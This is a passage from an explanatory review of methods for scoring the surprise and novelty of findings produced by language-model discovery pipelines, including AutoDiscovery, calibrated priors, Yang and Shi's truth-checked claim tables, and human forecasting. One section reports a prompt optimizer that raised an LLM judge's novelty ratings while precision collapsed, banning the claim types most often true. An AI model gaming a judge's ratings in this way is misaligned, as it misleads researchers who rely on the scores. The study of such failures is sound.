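4. It measures the distance from one curve to the other with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
5. It counts the hypothesis as a surprise only if the average of the curve has moved to the other side of 0.5, or exactly onto it.

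With GPT-4o, *n* was 30. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. The average falls from 25/32 = 0.78 to 28/62 = 0.45, and the divergence is about 7.6. This counts as a surprise because the average has crossed 0.5.

The 0.5 rule can count a hypothesis after a small change in the model's answers and exclude one after a much larger change. If a model answers yes 16 of 30 times before the test and 13 of 30 times after it, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48 and the hypothesis counts. If it answers yes all 30 times before and once after, the average falls from 0.97 to 0.52 and the hypothesis doesn't count, even though the evidence has overturned a unanimous answer. This happens because the formula gives the 30 answers before the test as much weight as the 30 after it.

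A February 2026 revision fixes the most serious part of this problem. It replaces the divergence with the change in the average, which makes the reward proportional to the size of the change. It also offers the model five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans moderately toward yes may answer yes nearly every time and so appear certain.

The revision keeps the explicit weighting of old and new answers because a model asked directly for its updated opinion may not take its earlier answer into account. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. When Agarwal and colleagues then showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its answer dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior information about health. The formula combined the two answers into 0.74.

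### Did people find the same things surprising?

AutoDiscovery ran on 21 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. To test whether the results would surprise people, Agarwal and colleagues took hypotheses from four of the data sets and had three people rate each one. The raters found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian version surprising (plus or minus about four points).

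They also tried rewards based on the model's stated opinion. People agreed with the model about whether a hypothesis was surprising only 11% of the time, compared with 15% for "interesting" and 21% for "useful". So the model's stated surprise was a poor guide to what people found surprising, but the shift in its probabilities was a fairly good one. Several pipelines for describing AI behavior, including the one for Gemini, rely on stated opinion.

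The raters' opinions also did little to distinguish the four versions. They rated hypotheses from all four about equally interesting (73% to 76%) and equally useful (78% to 80%).

The paper overstates the raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a broad area such as engineering or natural science, and signed up through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants. Half finished 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes or less. Some hypotheses concerned body weight or family income, which a chemist knows little more about than anyone else. Raters who called themselves highly familiar with the data found 62% of the hypotheses surprising, close to the rate for everyone else, but a specialist who had spent years on the same data might well have found fewer of them surprising.

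### Surprises that earlier findings had given away

AutoDiscovery estimates the prior probability of each hypothesis without taking its earlier findings into account. Some of the same researchers later criticized this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), because a finding can keep looking novel long after earlier findings have made it obvious.

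Descriptions of AI behavior would be very prone to this. Suppose a describer has confirmed that model A gives shorter answers than model B about cooking, travel and history. The next hypothesis is that A also gives shorter answers about gardening. A model that knows nothing of the earlier findings might give this a probability of 0.40, and 0.95 after seeing the counts. If it had first read the three earlier findings, it might have started at 0.85. The proposed score counts a surprise only if

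|average after the test − average given the earlier findings| ≥ 0.3

The change is 0.55 with the unchanging prior and 0.10 with the updated one, so gardening stops being a discovery.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had generated in five areas, showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. Runs of 200 hypotheses had contained about 85 surprises on average, and the update reduced that number by about 32, or 37%. The paper calls this 37% spurious. It is a net figure, because the update removed more than half of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, presumably where the earlier findings had suggested the wrong result. The researchers also chose the way of showing earlier findings that left the fewest surprises, which favors a high figure.

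Experts in neuroscience and social science checked the idea on 50 hypotheses each. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had marked as surprising, the experts thought earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Findings can be informative without being enough to predict the result, and the samples are small, but the problem seems real.

When the researchers used the updated score as the reward, the search found about as many lasting surprises as before. To find more, they had to change how it chose hypotheses. They skipped hypotheses that earlier findings were already relevant to, preferred ones unlike anything tested so far, and removed duplicates. Together these changes raised the number of lasting surprises by about 31%. Pope and colleagues' option of summarizing the differences already found is simpler and has a similar aim.

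The updated score can hide a finding that deserves another look because the earlier evidence was weak. If the three results about cooking, travel and history all came from one faulty judge, the fourth result would look expected, and nobody would check it.

### A prior with a scale

"Model A uses more tables" can be a dull or startling finding, depending on how many more. Unlike a yes-or-no probability, the *logit-based calibrated prior* takes the size of an effect into account, at least for correlations, which run from −1 (one quantity falls as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together).

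In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, GPT-4o predicts the correlation between two quantities from their descriptions alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one prediction contains many numbers with different probabilities. The researchers collect the possible values *r<sub>j</sub>* with their probabilities *p<sub>j</sub>* and blur each into a bell curve:

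*f*(*r*) = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>* · exp(−(*r* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)² / 2σ²)

*Z* makes the total probability equal 1. The researchers calibrated the width σ by trying different values on 300 known correlations and keeping the one that fitted best, 0.4. The surprise of an observed correlation is −ln *f*(*r*).

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o predicts a correlation of about 0.7 between daily temperature and ice cream sales, and the observed value is 0.8. In the other, it predicts 0.5 between household income and house prices, and the observed value is −0.2. If GPT-4o assigned all its probability to the predicted value, the scores would be about −0.2 for ice cream and 1.4 for housing. A model that spread its probability evenly over all possible correlations would score 0.7 on both.

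Calibration makes a large difference. When asked to state its own margin of error, GPT-4o gave 0.1 about three-quarters of the time. The resulting 95% ranges contained the true correlation only 49% of the time, so a score based on them would have produced frequent false alarms. With the tuned width, the ranges contained it 89% of the time.

They also tested whether the score picks out correlations that experts consider worth a hypothesis. Experts had earlier marked 15 such correlations in data about Chicago, and the researchers mixed these with 100 random ones. Eight of the ten correlations that the score ranked as most surprising were ones the experts had marked. Ranking by strength put none of the experts' correlations in the top 15, because very strong correlations tended to be trivial, such as those between the same quantity in two different years.

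Researchers have so far used this prior to score only correlations. For AI behavior, the natural equivalent would be a predicted difference in frequency, such as how many percentage points more often model A uses tables. Researchers would have to retune the prior's width, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of number. They would also have to describe the behavior before asking about it, so a poor label would make the score unreliable. For example, GPT-4o would rate "A has a more engaging tone" as quite likely, regardless of what behavior the seventh item actually captured.

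### Claims that researchers can check completely

A novel claim is worth little if it is false, and checking whether it is true usually takes a lot of work. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoids this problem by using two subjects where the answers already exist. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks, one for each way of assigning one of five operations to each of six connections. HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of a simple network.

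Language models propose claims about these tables, such as that a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing. NAS-Bench-201 has 1,740 possible claims of this form, of which 198 are true, meaning that the effect is in the same direction on three sets of images and is at least 2 percentage points on each. HPOBench has 296 possible claims, of which 41 are true by a similar rule.

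A panel of other language models rates every possible claim without seeing the table. The researchers adjust the ratings so that they match how often such claims are true. The score for a set of claims is

*R* = Σ (*T* − π)

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim with π = 0.2 earns 0.8, and a true claim that the panel was sure of earns almost nothing. One claim in the study was false with π = 0.97, so anyone who made it lost 0.97. (It was nearly true. The effect was 1.93 points on one set of images, just under the limit.)

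A high *R* doesn't require much accuracy. If a model makes ten claims with π = 0.9 and nine are true, *R* = 9 − 9 = 0. If it makes ten claims with π = 0.1 and three are true, *R* = 3 − 1 = 2. Yang and Shi therefore treat a gain in *R* as an improvement only if *precision*, the share of claims that are true, stays at or above 80% of its previous value.

They pre-registered the study, which means that they wrote down each prediction and the standard for passing before running the test.

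#### Draft thirty, keep ten

The main success was a procedure in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then kept 10 in a separate step. It was told to keep claims that it rated at least 55% likely but predicted other models would rate below 50%. Compared with asking for ten claims outright, this raised *R* from 1.10 to 2.87 per run and precision from 79% to 83%.

To estimate how much of this gain could be due to chance, Yang and Shi repeatedly resampled their 24 runs and recalculated it. In 90% of the samples, the gain was between 1.30 and 2.25. Because the same claims recurred across runs, they also resampled the claims, which widened the range to between 0.38 and 3.30. When they replaced the panel's ratings with Sonnet's own blind ratings, the wider range included zero. Ten claims account for almost all of the gain, and the largest contribution came from avoiding the false claim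 with π = 0.97.

The separate selection step seems to matter. Ten claims drawn at random from the same drafts gave an *R* of 1.32, barely better than asking for ten claims directly. Keeping the ten most likely claims did worse than drawing ten at random.

It isn't clear why the selection worked. When the researchers separately asked Sonnet for blind ratings, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of those it had dropped, so it wasn't following its instructions in a straightforward way. They tested the procedure with only one model on one table. When they applied the rule to GPT's claims, it helped on one table but not on the other.

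A describer could do the same with behavior categories by drafting 30, then keeping those that it rates as supported by the outputs but predicts other models would rate as unlikely. This would at least counter the tendency to report the most likely categories, though the gain would probably not be as large.

#### Real, shuffled and withheld results

Yang and Shi also let models run about 100 small experiments before making claims, using the two controls from the start of this section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the experiments and then saw the real results, the same results in shuffled order, or no results. The precision figures for the two controls can be calculated from ratios in the paper.

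| Table | Precision with real results | With shuffled results | With results withheld | Gain in *R* over shuffled | Gain in *R* over withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 50% | 19% | 69% | 1.40 | 0.89 |
| HPOBench | 95% | 58% | 90% | 1.42 | 0.85 |

GPT scored higher with real results than with either control on both tables, which is good evidence that it used them. The size of the gain depends on the control. Shuffled results not only removed information but also misled GPT, which treated them as real and made many false claims. A describer that reads shuffled outputs may similarly report differences that aren't there. It is therefore safer to run both controls, because a comparison with shuffled outputs alone would exaggerate how much the describer learns from real ones.

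On NAS-Bench-201, giving GPT the real results also made it less accurate than giving it none. It made fewer safe claims and more that the panel doubted, which raised its *R*. By Yang and Shi's own standard for precision, this doesn't count as an improvement. On HPOBench, precision didn't drop, but asking GPT for 40 claims at once worked just as well and cost less.

#### A mistake that passed three tests

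In the early stages, the panel gave only the probability that an effect was *higher* under some condition. The researchers subtracted this from 100% to get the probability that it was *lower*. But the result also included the probability of no real difference, which the panel usually thought most likely, so every "lower" claim looked probable. No true "lower" claim could therefore count as surprising, although more than half of all true claims were "lower" claims.

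Models that saw experimental results appeared to make more discoveries because they happened to make more "higher" claims. Three rounds of pre-registered tests confirmed this apparent advantage for Claude models before an outside audit found the flaw. The advantage disappeared when the panel rated all three outcomes.

The same mistake would be easy to make when comparing AI models. A low probability that model A hedges more than model B doesn't mean B probably hedges more. A fair score needs separate probabilities for A hedging more, B hedging more, and no clear difference.

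### What happens when a model judges novelty

Many researchers would find it simpler to have a strong model rate novelty from 1 to 10. Yang and Shi tested what happens when a system tries to raise such a rating. They had a language model rewrite the instructions for proposing claims so that a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, would rate the claims higher on novelty and quality.

The ratings went up, and precision fell by 46% to 68% across three models and two tables. When Opus proposed claims about HPOBench, for instance, its combined rating rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20, while precision dropped from 90% to 42%.

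The optimizer had banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. In earlier runs, the judge had tended to rate claims as more novel when the panel thought them unlikely, and unlikely claims are mostly false. Anything that rewards novelty without checking truth will tend to favor false claims.

*R* would not always have revealed the problem. For two of the six combinations of model and table, it rose while precision collapsed, partly because the panel also doubted the false claims, so they lowered *R* only slightly. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the optimized claims higher for novelty but lower for quality. These results come from a single set of optimized instructions, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

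Pipelines that describe AI behavior are somewhat less likely to produce categories tailored to the ratings if they validate categories before rating them. The Gemini project's model rated how interesting its groups were, but it didn't generate new groups to raise those ratings. The risk arises when developers tune the describing model's prompt until the ratings improve.

None of Yang and Shi's claims concern how an AI model writes or behaves, but researchers could in principle build a complete table for that. They could take 50 kinds of prompt and 200 features, such as tables or apologies, and count every feature in the answers of several models. A describer would then make claims about the table without seeing all of it. But someone would have to list the features first, and a feature like a question in the seventh item would not be on the list. The method can therefore test whether describers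 find unexpected combinations of named features, which account for most of the surprise in the published discoveries, but not whether they find features that have no name yet.

### Asking people

In 2023 work on goal-driven discovery, Zhong and colleagues treated novelty as separate from truth and relevance. Their rubric rates a discovery's novelty by whether a person could think of it in five minutes without looking at the texts, which is in effect a no-data baseline for people. For example, most people comparing airline reviews by first-class and economy passengers would think of legroom well within that time. This measure is the most closely connected to AI behavior of those covered here, because their collection of problems includes pairs of language models.

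Raters are prone to hindsight, so it would be better to have people spend five minutes writing down their guesses before they see a habit described. If 20 researchers do this and none mentions the habit, that is much stronger evidence of novelty than 20 ratings of "novel" given afterwards.

Written guesses will miss almost every specific finding, so researchers could also collect forecasts. Before releasing any results, they would show people a list of statements and ask how likely each one is to be true. If the average forecast for "the model mentions goblins more often than its predecessor" is 2%, and a count confirms the statement, the surprise is −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, compared with 1 bit if the forecast had been 50%.

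The list has to include many false statements. Otherwise, forecasters will infer that an odd statement, such as one about goblins, is true because it is on the list. Even then, reading a statement makes it seem more likely than it would have seemed unprompted. Yang and Shi cite research showing that people's probabilities depend on how the possible outcomes are described and drift toward an even split among the options given. Forecasts will therefore tend to understate how surprising the true statements are.

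Forecasting has been used in other fields. Yang and Shi cite work in which people and models forecast experimental results, including one paper in which models predict the results of AI research. AutoDiscovery's survey was also a kind of forecast. Raters marked how far they believed each hypothesis on a scale from false to true, and a finding presumably counted as surprising when the result disagreed with their belief.

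Another option is to choose a describer whose training data ended before the behavior became known. For example, a model whose training data ended before GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 can't have read about ChatGPT's goblins, so if it reports them after reading the outputs, it found them there. A newer describer might recognize the goblins as a famous case.

Older models are also weaker, so a fair comparison needs some habits that both describers could have read about. Suppose the older describer names a recently described habit in 4 of 20 runs and the newer one names it in 16, a gap of 60 percentage points. On habits that both could have read about, they succeed in 12 and 16 of 20 runs, a gap of 20 points. The newer describer's advantage from having read about the recent habit would then be roughly the remaining 40 points. This estimate assumes that being weaker lowers the older describer's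 success rate equally on both kinds of habit, and that nobody discussed the recent habit under another name before the older describer's training cutoff.

None of the discoveries in the previous section came with recorded forecasts or a comparison of this kind, but related checks exist for other subjects. Yang and Shi tried their judge-optimized instructions on a private table that no model could have seen in training, and precision fell from 40% to 3%. The work on the calibrated prior used 84 correlations whose direction GPT-4o had predicted correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fictional circumstances that would reverse each one, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. GPT-4o then predicted the reversed direction 95% of the time, so it was reasoning from the description and not just recalling known results. A similar test might work for AI behavior. A language model could be given a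 fictional account of how developers trained another model, then asked to predict the trained model's habits.

### Surprising to whom?

Every score that uses a model's probabilities measures surprise to that model, but researchers want to know what would surprise them. Yang and Shi state that *R* is "not surprise to experts or to the literature". The AutoDiscovery paper likewise describes surprise to a model as only a proxy for novelty to people.

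A category's novelty to a model can differ from its novelty to the engineering team. The model's training data may include an obscure paper that no engineer on the team knows, which could lead the model to dismiss a finding the team would value. This is a stated limitation of the calibrated prior. The model may also lack information that the team has. Safety researchers had discussed some chatbot habits for months before anyone published them, and a panel of models with older training data would rate them all as discoveries.

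Changing the panel can also change the conclusion. In Yang and Shi's study, running experiments seemed to help Opus on NAS-Bench-201 whenever GPT was on the panel, but there was no clear gain when the panel had only the weaker Claude models. A likely reason is that GPT already predicted many of the safe claims that Opus made without experiments, so those claims stopped earning credit. Yang and Shi recommend a panel that has at least as much knowledge as the model making the claims. With a weaker panel, a describer can score highly for repeating what it has read.

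A stronger panel is of limited help for AI behavior because its models will have been trained on much the same writing about AI as the describer. If that writing contains no word for a behavior, the behavior may surprise the whole panel, and experts too. But merely odd statements will also surprise the panel, and the same ones will tend to surprise all its members, so their agreement is weak evidence of novelty.

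AutoDiscovery's 67% is the best evidence that a model's surprise resembles people's, but it doesn't measure how many findings would surprise experts but not the model. Suppose a pipeline confirms 1,000 findings and 100 of them surprise a model. If 67% of those also surprise experts, the model has picked out 67 good findings. But if experts would also be surprised by 10% of the other 900, a researcher who reads only the 100 that surprised the model will miss another 90.

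Researchers could measure this gap by asking experts to forecast a random sample of findings, including ones the model rated as boring. Yang and Shi adjust their panel's ratings to match how often claims are true. With enough forecasts, researchers could similarly adjust a panel's ratings to match what experts expect, and use the adjusted ratings to rank findings that no expert has time to read. They would need to update the adjustment regularly, since experts stop being surprised by a habit soon after they hear of it.
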